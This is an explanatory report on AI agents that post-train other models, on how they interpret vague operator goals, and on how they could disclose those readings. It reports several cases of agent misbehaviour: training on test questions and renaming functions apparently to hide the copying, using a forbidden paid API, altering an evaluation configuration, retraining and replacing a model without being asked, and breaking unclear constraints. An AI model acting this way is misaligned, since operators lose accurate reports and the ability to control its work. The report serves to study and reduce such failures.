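# Making AI agents disclose how they interpreted their instructions when they post-train other models

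## How an AI agent post-trains a model, and where it has to interpret its instructions

Post-training is the stage of building a language model that comes after pre-training on large amounts of text. It shapes how the model behaves, including how it answers questions, when it refuses and what tone it takes. Engineers have traditionally done this work, but AI agents (language models that can run commands, write code and search the web for hours without help) can now do a growing part of it. A person or team, called the operator, gives the agent a goal. The agent collects or writes training data, runs the training and returns a changed model, called the target model.

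Operators tend to state goals in ordinary language, which can have more than one meaning. The agent has to choose one, and its choice affects thousands of training examples and, through them, the target model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. The operator may see only a short summary. Disclosure here means that the agent tells the operator which meanings it saw, which one it acted on, and where in the work that choice took effect.

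### Three ways of training a model further

A model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, has learned to predict the next piece of a text and little else. Given a customer's question, it may well write more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) sorts post-training techniques into three methods.

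In supervised fine-tuning, someone collects prompts and writes a good answer to each. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable, so the model learns to imitate them, including their habits and omissions. In *MaxText Expands Post-Training Capabilities*, Wei and Yu (2026) call supervised fine-tuning the primary method for getting a pre-trained model to follow particular instructions or do well at niche tasks.

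Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better answer in each pair. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one and less likely to produce answers like the worse one. This method requires someone to judge which answer is better, but not to write a perfect one.

Reinforcement learning needs neither. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can be a short program, such as one that compares the model's final number with the known solution of a maths problem, or another language model that uses a rubric, a written list of criteria.

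All three methods therefore depend on an input (the example answers, the preference labels or the grader) that contains a judgement about what good behaviour is. When an agent runs the job, it usually makes that input itself.

### What agents can already do

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill by giving agents a whole post-training job. Each run paired one of four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science questions, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agent got a single H100 graphics processor, ten hours and open internet access, but no starter code or data. It had to submit a trained model, which the researchers scored on the benchmark. They ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 pairings.

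In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. It wrote a list of seven tasks, tested the model on 20 problems before training (it solved none), searched the web for coding datasets and wrote a training script with a filter to exclude test problems. The first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran for almost six hours and timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, and the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent started a last round on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%, and it copied the result into the delivery folder. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude.

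The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all pairings. The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training, and the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' developers post-trained and released, averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training improved scores less, so a hard mathematics test and a graduate-level science test account for about 45% of the weight.

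The 23.2% looks less impressive given that the same base models reach 18.1% with no training if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues think an agent can get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by teaching a model to follow instructions and put its answers in the expected format. But agents have beaten professional teams on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own release, built for general use, scored 67%.

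Scores have kept rising. In the later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the best agent scores 27.9%. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a fixed set of tools and workflows for training jobs, which raised its average from 23.21% to 26.94%. They used a different graphics processor, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the originals. The benchmark's public leaderboard, which Epoch AI charts, lists each entry's average score and the software the agent ran in. Any particular figure soon goes out of date. Rank and colleagues recorded 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% for Opus 4.6, models roughly six months apart.

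None of this tests what an agent does with a vague goal. Rank and colleagues asked for "maximum performance" on a named benchmark and supplied a script that returned the score at any time, so an agent unsure whether to include a dataset could try it and check the score. They also told agents in the prompt never to ask the user for feedback and to do whatever "make[s] most sense to you". That instruction does little harm when the agent has a score to improve, but with a loosely worded goal it would leave the agent to guess.

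Even here someone had to interpret the task, but Rank and colleagues had done so in advance and recorded their choices in their paper. For health advice, they kept 245 conversations from a larger set, choosing those that had at least five turns, criteria for how complete an answer is, and at most two criteria that take points away. This selection reflects one interpretation of "good health advice" that favours full answers. In a delegated job without a benchmark, the agent has to make such decisions itself.

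### Implementation, interpretation and breach

An agent makes hundreds of decisions in ten hours, and an operator has no use for a list of them all. Many are implementation choices, which affect how the agent reaches the target but not what the target is. Examples are the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and whether to retrain every weight or train a small set of added ones. GPT-5.3 Codex trained only added weights almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro retrained every weight in about two thirds of cases. An operator might care that training only added weights is cheaper, but choosing between the two methods doesn't involve deciding what the model should be like.

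An interpretation choice settles what an instruction means where the wording allows more than one reading, and changes how the target model behaves. A breach is an act that a stated rule forbids. The operator's likely complaint is a fair guide to telling them apart. "I would have done it differently" suggests an implementation choice, "that isn't what I meant" suggests an interpretation choice, and "I told you not to" suggests a breach.

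PostTrainBench found many cases of agents breaking rules, and those described here did not depend on what an instruction meant. The rules barred agents from training on test questions, and a language model judge checked each run's code for violations. It raised 23 flags for the agents in an extended round of testing. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 flags in 84 runs. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid API to generate training data, but used it after struggling for hours with garbled output. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context by then.

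Other cases are harder to classify. The function-calling dataset has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently breaking the rule by mistake. Kimi K2.5 read the health benchmark's evaluation files, extracted its themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but the rule given to the agent forbade using test data "for training (neither questions, nor answers)", and an agent could argue that grading criteria are neither. Rules can therefore need interpreting too, and an operator would want to know when an agent has resolved such a doubt in its own favour.

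Whether a choice counts as implementation or interpretation also depends on the goal. Opus 4.5 cut 203,178 coding examples to 20,000 to save time, and one large batch of coding exercises probably works about as well as another. If the examples were customer conversations and the goal concerned tone, the same cut could remove most of the conversations in which a warning matters, and so change the target model in the respect the operator cared about.

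This distinction affects who can check the agent's work. Anyone with the rule and the code can look for a breach, so a judge could do it without knowing what the operator wanted. An interpretation choice can't be checked this way, because it arises where the operator's instructions don't specify what to do. Only the operator can say whether the agent chose well, and only after learning that there was a choice.

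### One vague instruction and three readings

For example, an online pharmacy might have a customer-support model that tends to lecture people. It answers some questions about alcohol and medicines with a warning and a remark about drinking habits, and it declines to answer others. The head of support gives an agent access to the model and this instruction: "Make our support model less preachy but still responsible."

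A sensible person could interpret the instruction in at least three ways. The difference shows when a customer asks about having wine with a prescription opioid painkiller.

| Reading | What the agent trains for | What the model then tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drop the moral commentary, keep the safety warnings | "Please don't drink while you're taking it. Alcohol and this painkiller both slow your breathing, and together they can kill. If you've already had some and feel very drowsy or short of breath, call emergency services." |
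| B | Shorten or drop the warnings too | "Best to skip the wine until you've finished the tablets." |
| C | Refuse less often | "Alcohol and this painkiller both slow your breathing, so the mix is dangerous. It may also be worth asking yourself why you want a drink while you're unwell." |

People use "preachy" to mean moralising, piling on caveats, or declining to help, and the word "responsible" doesn't settle which is meant. Under reading A, a responsible model must state the danger. Under reading B, the agent could claim that advising against the wine is responsible enough. Reading C leaves the lecture in place, which would puzzle the head of support if customers had complained about lectures, but makes good sense if they had mostly complained about being turned away. An agent could also combine A and C.

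The three resulting models would be hard to tell apart on most of the questions the pharmacy receives. For example, none of them would have reason to warn, lecture or refuse a customer who asks about a late parcel. An operator who tests the new model on a dozen everyday questions could therefore approve any of the three.

### Where the job fixes a reading

Before any training, the agent has to decide whether the job calls for changing the model's weights. The pharmacy's agent might instead rewrite the standing instructions that the support model receives with every conversation. The AI security company Irregular describes a real case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026). Researchers told a coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs from an AI application, and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training,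 weights or deployment. The agent took the request to mean retraining the model behind the application and replacing it with the new version. "The system" could have meant only the software around the model, or the model as well, and the agent acted on the wider reading.

Once the agent has decided to train, it needs a plan. Yu and colleagues' workflow requires the agent to name the main problem, choose an objective and an intervention, and define a concrete criterion of success for each round. PostTrainBench supplies most of this, and their agent spent much of its first two hours fitting itself to the test, working on the test's prompts and templates and on data that resembled the test. The pharmacy has no such test, so the agent must invent the criterion. Counting moralising sentences moves it towards reading A, counting caveats or words towards B, and setting a target refusal rate towards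 C. One line of a planning file can therefore settle the reading before any training examples exist.

The agent turns that line into behaviour through the training data. Agents sometimes write the examples themselves. When Opus 4.5 trained a model for health advice, it made up patient messages, including one about headaches over the past few days, and wrote the answers. The pharmacy's agent would do the same with customer questions, and the answers it wrote would either explain the danger of mixing wine with painkillers or leave it out. Its choice of questions matters as much, since a model will hardly learn to refuse less from data that contains nothing it used to refuse.

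Most of the interpretation may happen at this stage. Rank and colleagues examined the training scripts and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. They found only one attempt at preference training. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning (Sonnet 4.6 in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%), and only where a program could check the answers. The agents otherwise mostly refined their data and settings, writing up to ten versions of a script for one task. Benchmarks may not predict what agents do with a goal about tone, but a program can check even less of such a goal, so agents seem likely to rely heavily on written examples there too.

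The next step is filtering, where an agent can switch from one reading of its instructions to another without deciding to. In the workflow of Yu and colleagues, a validation step removes corrupted, duplicated or unrealistic examples, then approves the dataset or sends it back. The pharmacy's agent would add a filter against preachy answers. If it did this quickly, by deleting every example that contains phrases such as "you should not" or "please be careful", it would also delete safety warnings that use the same phrases. This would turn a dataset written for reading A into one for reading B.

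If the job includes a grader, its criteria also reflect an interpretation of the instructions. A rubric that deducts points for "unnecessary caveats" leaves the grading model to decide whether a warning about slowed breathing is necessary. Coding tests have had the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an earlier benchmark in which many task descriptions allowed several valid interpretations but the tests covered only one.

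Most choices during training are about implementation, but a few depend on how the agent interprets its instructions. The agent decides how much ordinary support conversation to mix in with the new examples and how many times to go through them, which affects how far the new manner spreads beyond the questions it was meant for. In preference training, the labels reflect the agent's interpretation. If the shorter of two answers usually wins, the model learns to be brief, and warnings are easy to cut. For reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues require the agent to state the reward it actually used, a small disclosure in a system they built to raise scores.

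A training job also saves several versions of the model, called checkpoints, and the agent has to choose which to deliver. On PostTrainBench it can choose the one with the highest score. The pharmacy's agent might have one checkpoint that never preaches but omits the warning in one answer out of ten, and another that always includes the warning but occasionally preaches. If the agent compares them only on preachiness, it will choose the first. It could then deliver a model closer to reading B, even though it planned and wrote its data for reading A.

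The final report comes too late to change how the agent interpreted its instructions, but it largely determines whether the operator learns of that interpretation. Agents differ in what they disclose. Gemini 3 Pro once trained a model with the wrong conversation template, then altered the model's configuration so that the evaluation script would apply a different template from the one the researchers had set. It described the workaround in its closing message to the user. Opus 4.6, in one of its flagged runs, copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which Rank and colleagues read as an attempt to hide the copying. A report can also be accurate but omit something important. If the pharmacy's agent truthfully writes that it "removed preachy examples", the head of support can't tell from the report that it removed the warnings too, even though the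 filtering script lists the deleted phrases. A silent decision is a choice like this one, which someone could find in the code or data but which the agent's report does not state.

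## Listing the possible readings of an instruction before acting

An agent can avoid making some decisions silently by listing the reasonable readings of its instruction before it writes any training data. It merges readings that would produce the same model, then looks for prompts on which the remaining ones lead to different answers. Finally, it asks the operator which answer is right, or picks a reading and says which one it picked. These steps add minutes to a process that already includes hours of training.

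### From an instruction to a test prompt

The pharmacy's agent could look for words with more than one possible meaning in "less preachy but still responsible". It might list reading A (drop the moral commentary, keep the safety warnings), reading B (shorten or drop the warnings too) and reading C (refuse less often), then add "Stop telling customers how to live" and "Let customers make up their own minds".

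The agent should put a sample answer next to each reading, because a reading can sound clear without settling what the model being trained would tell a customer. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small language model to give an answer with each reading. In one example, the request is for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget. The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model has to state both readings and write a database query for each. Saparina and Lapata call a request ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers, and they expect five readings at most.

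The agent should drop "Let customers make up their own minds" because it could mean fewer lectures or fewer refusals, so it only restates the ambiguity. "Stop telling customers how to live" leads to the same answers as reading A, so the agent can merge the two. With database queries, an agent can easily check whether two readings match by running both and comparing the results. It can't train five models to see whether they differ, but it can get a rough idea by adding each reading in turn to the existing model's standing instructions and comparing the answers.

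Merging readings spares the operator pointless questions. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. Authorisation is easy to overlook. Two plans might produce the same model, but if one involves training on real customers' messages, the agent still has reason to ask whether it may use them.

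The agent now needs prompts that separate the readings that are left. This one separates reading A from reading B:

> "My doctor has put me on an opioid painkiller. Can I have a glass of wine with dinner?"

Of those two models, only the one trained for reading A would name the danger. Distinguishing reading C from the others requires a prompt that the current model refuses, such as the last one in this table.

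| Customer's question | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Gives the tracking status | Gives the tracking status | Gives the tracking status |
| "Can I have wine with my opioid painkiller?" | States the danger | Advises against it, without the danger | States the danger and comments on the drinking |
| "I drank a lot last night. When can I take my sleeping tablet?" | Declines, without a lecture | Declines in a few words | Answers |

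If the agent decides to ask, it can send the last two rows to the head of support. If it goes ahead without asking, it should state its assumption in terms of the same prompts, for example: "I took 'preachy' to mean moral commentary. Customers who ask about wine and opioids will still hear that the mix can kill." Either way, the chosen reading then goes into a written specification. Whether a busy operator reads and acts on a list of assumptions is a separate question.

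### When to ask and when to assume

The agent should ask when it expects to lose more time by guessing than by waiting for an answer. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that reading A is not what the head of support meant. A wrong guess wastes a 10-hour run, so the expected loss from acting on reading A is 0.4 × 10 = 4 hours. An answer takes only one hour to arrive, so the agent should ask.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general form of this rule. The agent estimates how well it can expect to do by acting now and by asking a question first, averaging the second estimate over the possible answers. The difference is the value of the question. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking, picks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking when no question has a positive net value. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related quantity, expected regret, to study when people ask rather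 than act.

The general form helps when one answer may leave more than one reading possible. Say the 40% consists of a 25% chance of reading B and a 15% chance of reading C. The agent asks only whether the warnings should stay, so a "no" points to reading B and a "yes" leaves A and C. The chance of a wasted run falls from 40% to 15%, and the expected loss falls from 4 hours to 1.5. The question saves an expected 2.5 hours, so it is still worth an hour's wait. After a "yes", reading C has a 20% chance (15 out of the remaining 75), which is an expected loss of 2 hours, so a second question would be worthwhile too. It's better to send both questions in one message and wait once.

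The 40% is the least reliable number in this calculation because the agent has to estimate it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models have only a limited ability to judge their own uncertainty. But a rough estimate can be enough. With a 10-hour run and a one-hour wait, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 10%, so an agent that estimates 40% when the true chance is 20% is still right to ask.

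The other two numbers depend on the job. The loss is ten hours only if somebody notices the mistake. If nobody does, the pharmacy gives customers a model that doesn't tell them a mixture can kill, so the agent should ask even if the chance of error is small. But a 20-minute trial run on a few hundred examples puts only 8 minutes at risk, and the agent may do better to run it and show the result. Waiting can also waste less time than it seems. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that keep working until the reply comes. The pharmacy's agent could set up its training script and measure how often the current model refuses, which it needs to do under every reading.

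Agents don't seem to apply this rule unprompted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. On household planning, an agent made to reason explicitly about the value of each answer satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

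### What agents do with incomplete instructions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents behave when an instruction is vague or incomplete. The researchers wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as summarising access logs or scheduling a meeting, then made six worse versions of each by blurring or removing one of three things: the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). In the meeting task, the complete version tells the agent not to open certain protected files. The blurred version forbids only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions present the protected files as useful for the job. The researchers scored every version against the complete instruction. Five models, each in four agent programs, produced 20,160 runs.

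| What changed | Runs that finished | Finished but broke a constraint | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 0.9% | 13.2% |
| Goal removed | 13.8% | 1.3% | 31.8% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Context removed | 21.0% | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| Constraint blurred | 72.3% | 38.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraint removed | 77.5% | 77.5% | 4.9% |

Each percentage in the table is a share of all runs in its row. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of runs, and they finished but broke a constraint in only 0.5% of runs. When a constraint was unclear or absent, they finished about as often, but 77.5% of the finished runs across those two rows broke it.

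The bottom row overstates the problem because nobody gave those agents the rule. In the meeting task, the version without the rule even encouraged the agent to use any validation material that looked useful. In the row for blurred constraints, which is a fairer measure, just over half of the finished runs broke the constraint.

The last column matters most for fine-tuning. Agents asked most often when they had no goal and couldn't proceed, and least often when they could finish without an answer. The pharmacy's instruction is one they could finish without asking about, because an agent can train a good model under any of the three readings. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers from the runs with complete instructions. Answers would have raised the success rate by an estimated 24.1 percentage points when the goal was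 missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraint was missing, because so few agents asked.

Agents that do ask tend to stop early. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent started from an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions. The client was a language model that knew all the requirements but answered only what the agent asked. The agent decided when to stop asking, then wrote the software without further help. When it stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed between 33.6% and 53.7% of the missing requirements, depending on the model. These figures exclude unusually short and long conversations. They would have been higher if partly explained requirements had counted as disclosed, or if the client had been more forthcoming.

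Even so, the questions helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6% of tasks without asking anything, on 49% when it asked questions before coding, and on 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. When Li and colleagues let it alternate between questions and coding, it passed all the tests on only 26% of tasks. They suspect that agents mix up old assumptions with new answers. A fine-tuning agent could easily do the same, since examples written under an abandoned reading stay in the dataset until someone removes them.

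Both benchmarks concern general computer work or programming. Only one of AM-Bench's 48 tasks involves fine-tuning, and it is adapted from an exercise in training a small set of added weights. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to post-training, because its agents train predictive models on tables of data. In one task, the original instruction was to predict a bicycle-hire count. The researchers renamed the count column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and told the agent to "predict value". Across 51 such tasks, the five agents trained on the wrong column in 39–63% of runs. At most 4% of their final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let the user correct it, even though some agents had noted it in their working. When the researchers let the agents ask one short question, GPT-5.4 used the right column in 71% of runs, up from 27%, and Gemini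 3.1 Pro in 96%, up from 55%.

The decoy columns are artificial because nothing in the task hints at the right one, whereas a real operator's complaints and past messages usually offer some clue. A column name is also much easier to ask about than a tone of voice. There doesn't yet seem to be a published test that measures how many of the sensible readings agents list when given a fine-tuning goal like the pharmacy's, so the case for listing readings in this setting rests on results from related tasks.

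### Readings that never make the list

The model that writes the list is the same one that would otherwise have guessed, so the list may be incomplete. If the model doesn't identify refusals as a possible meaning of "preachy", it will leave out reading C, and the operator may assume the two listed readings are the only ones.

Saparina and Lapata prompted a large model, Qwen3 235B, to list every reading of an ambiguous request. It found all the valid readings for 18.3% of the database questions and 45.5% of the questions about a passage of text. Sampling many separate answers from the same model didn't recover the missing readings. A far smaller model, which they trained by rewarding it for finding every valid answer, reached 74.1% and 61.0%. However, it often gave extra readings for passage questions that had only one.

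Several different models could each write a list, and the lists could be pooled. There is some reason to expect this to help, since *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that models followed widely different strategies for asking questions on a benchmark of 285 underspecified tasks. But models that differ in when they ask may still overlook the same reading, especially if they learned from similar text, and direct evidence on pooled lists is lacking. The operator's records may be a better source. If the pharmacy's file contains many complaints from customers whom the model turned away, the agent can find reading C there without having to think of it.

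### Too many questions, or no answer yet

A longer list gives the operator more to read. Stoisser and colleagues tried one prompt that encouraged questions and another that discouraged them, and no model struck the right balance on both of their sets of tasks. When encouraged, agents asked about tasks that were already clear, and 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions on the column tasks were about style preferences. When discouraged, GPT-5.4 never asked which measure of success to use, even when the instruction didn't give one. The burden is greater for operators who run many agents, because one person has to handle the questions from every job. The ask-or-assume rule allows for this if it counts the operator's time as well as the agent's wait. With that extra time counted, the agent would ask about the warnings and only state its assumption about greetings.

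The operator may not have an answer, which is a harder problem. The head of support wanted the lectures to stop and may never have thought about what should happen to the warnings. The simulated clients in SWE-Clar and Ambig-DS worked from facts fixed in advance, so neither benchmark tests this. Real clients seem less sure of what they want. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements that came up after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Some of those clients may have forgotten to mention something, but others probably found out what they wanted by seeing work in progress.

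Such an operator can choose between two example answers more easily than they can answer an abstract question. They may have no ready answer to "How much risk information should the model provide?", but most people in the head of support's position could choose in seconds between two replies to the customer with the opioid prescription, one that names the danger and one that doesn't. Models seem able to write suitable examples, at least for simpler tasks. When Saparina and Lapata had people check whether their trained model's answers matched the readings beside them, about nine in ten answers did. The argument for pairs rests mostly on common sense so far, without a direct comparison against plain questions.

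The agent has to construct the pairs carefully, because an answer written for reading A is usually longer than one written for reading B. An operator who picks the shorter answer may want brevity and not object to the warning. The agent can check by adding a third answer: "Please don't. Together they can stop your breathing." If the head of support picks that one, she wants short answers that still name the danger, a reading that wasn't on the agent's list.

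## Turning a vague goal into a written specification

Suppose the head of support picks the short answer that still names the danger. Her decision exists only in one message, and the agent has thousands of training examples to write. The agent first uses the reading she chose to draft a specification, which is a written statement of the intended behaviour with rules and example cases. It makes the training data and graders from this specification only after she has corrected or approved it.

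*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for writing the rules that models use to classify conversations. A person points out a problem, such as professional criticism that the system wrongly flagged. The AI revises the relevant section of the rules and checks it against the rest. The person then accepts the revision, rejects it or gives new directions.

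Approval also makes some later mistakes easier for other people to catch. Once she has approved a rule that keeps the safety warnings, dropping them breaks that rule, whereas before anything was written down it was a choice about how to interpret the goal.

### A specification for the pharmacy

The agent's draft could be as short as this:

1. If what the customer asks about could seriously harm them, the answer names the harm.
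2. The answer does not comment on the customer's habits or motives.
3. A warning takes no more than two short sentences.
4. The answer declines only when a safe reply depends on the customer's medical details, and it then refers the customer to the pharmacist.

Rule 1 takes priority over rules 2 and 3.

| Borderline question | Wanted answer | What the case settles |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I have wine with my opioid painkiller?" | "Please don't. Together they can stop your breathing." | A very short warning is enough if it names the harm |
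| "I drank a lot last night. When can I take my sleeping tablet?" | "I can't give you a safe time. Alcohol and sleeping tablets both slow your breathing, so please ring our pharmacist first." | Even an answer that declines gives the reason |
| "I drink heavily every night. Is paracetamol all right?" | "Together they can damage your liver. Please check with our pharmacist before you take any." | The answer may refer to a habit if the danger depends on it |

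The line about priority matters because the rules can conflict. Some medicines have more dangers than fit into two short sentences, and without a stated priority, the model writing the data has to decide whether to cut a danger or exceed the limit. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to detect such omissions. The method keeps a list of principles fixed and changes only how the verdicts on each principle are combined, for example by majority vote or by giving the whole list to a language model. If the ways of combining them lead to different decisions, the text has left something out. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, cite research in which different ways of applying one set of principles agreed only 73% of the time.

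### From the specification to 5,000 examples

Developers have trained models from written rules for several years. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised its own answers against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote them to produce training data. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trained models to reason about the text of safety rules before answering. Both companies have also published long documents about how their models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Model Spec Midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues published in 2026, adds a stage in which the model learns from synthetic documents about its specification. It also includes a pipeline that turns a specification into example conversations.

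Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reused that pipeline in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* to study how training a model on one value changes its other values. They wrote a four-sentence specification for each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. One value, "no_preachy_tone", rules out unsolicited moralising and paternalistic judgements, which is close to reading A. Other values cover excessive warnings and needless refusals, so the list separates the meanings that the pharmacy's instruction combined in the word "preachy".

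For each value, the pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model reads the specification and thinks of 100 domains of conversation in which the value matters.
2. It writes realistic and varied user queries for each domain.
3. Another open model, or the same one, answers each query with the specification as its system prompt, or standing instructions. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B.
4. A filter removes answers that are poor or don't follow the specification, which leaves 5,000 examples, an average of 50 per domain.

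Liu and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train four base models on each dataset.

An agent could run the same pipeline on the pharmacy's specification, but it would still have to interpret the text at every step. If none of the 100 domains involves mixing medicines, the target model will see few examples of rule 1. When the generator answers a question about hay-fever tablets, it has to decide whether drowsiness counts as serious harm. The filter has to make the same decision, and if one model does both jobs, it will probably approve its own interpretation. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) suggests a partial check on the filter. An answer that breaks one rule fails the whole set, so a model that finds a broken rule but passes the answer overall is inconsistent.

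Even standard wording can determine how an instruction is interpreted. The sample specification from Liu and colleagues ranks its one value above all the assistant's other goals and the user's requests. That suits an experiment that isolates one value. But if the pharmacy's agent used the same template for a rule against preaching, tone would take priority over safety warnings, and the "still responsible" part of the instruction would be lost.

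### How much readers of one rule disagree

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much room a rule leaves for interpretation. They showed several judges the same rule and the same conversation, and asked whether the AI's answer complied. If a share *p* of the judges say yes, the disagreement is the entropy of their verdicts:

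*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. A rule's score is its average over many conversations.

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution and had five open models judge conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. One rule, much like the pharmacy's instruction, requires ethical awareness without a condescending or condemnatory tone. It scored 0.39, about what a lone dissenter in just over half of the conversations would produce.

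Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies. The most disputed rule, at 0.81, requires an answer to "clearly recognize" a right to equality. A judge reading a chat about spreadsheet formulas has to decide whether an answer that never mentions equality breaks this rule.

He and colleagues first tried to reduce disagreement by prompting the judges with 12 interpretive strategies, based on principles that American courts use to interpret laws. Under the "narrow" strategy, a judge keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words and doesn't guess at their purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, a judge serves the rule's purpose even where that departs from the literal text. The other ten are more specific. Under "negative implication", for example, a judge treats a list as complete, and under "surplus meaning", a judge assumes that every word adds something. If the pharmacy required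 warnings about "alcohol, sedatives and driving", a judge using the broad strategy would also expect a warning about grapefruit juice, which interferes with some medicines, but a judge who treated the list as complete would not.

They tested the strategies on the five rules that had divided the judges most, using 5,000 conversations.

| What the answer must do | Score with no strategy | Lowest score with a strategy |
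|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad) |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation, which reads the parts of a rule as compatible) |

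No strategy worked best for every rule. The broad strategy lowered disagreement about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.40, but slightly raised disagreement about the human-control rule, to 0.66. Leaving the strategy out also affects interpretation, because the judges tended to read broadly without one. An agent that adds a reading strategy to a specification should therefore test it on each rule and tell the operator which one it used.

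### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

He and colleagues also tried changing the rule. They prompted one judge model with each of the 12 strategies in turn to stand in for 12 readers. A smaller model received a rule and three conversations on which those readers had disagreed, and wrote ten new versions of it. The program kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when a round improved the score by less than 0.01. In a variant of the experiment, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement among the readers and 20% for staying close to the original wording.

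They scored the results on 5,000 conversations that the process had not used. Seven people also judged whether each new version had substantially changed the rule's meaning. These are the best versions that most of the seven accepted, with the rules shortened:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
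| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

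The scores fell sharply, but a lower score doesn't mean a better rule, because a rewrite can make a rule easier to agree on while changing its meaning. Most of the reviewers said that the loop without reinforcement learning kept the meaning of only one of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which readers can easily check for in an answer.

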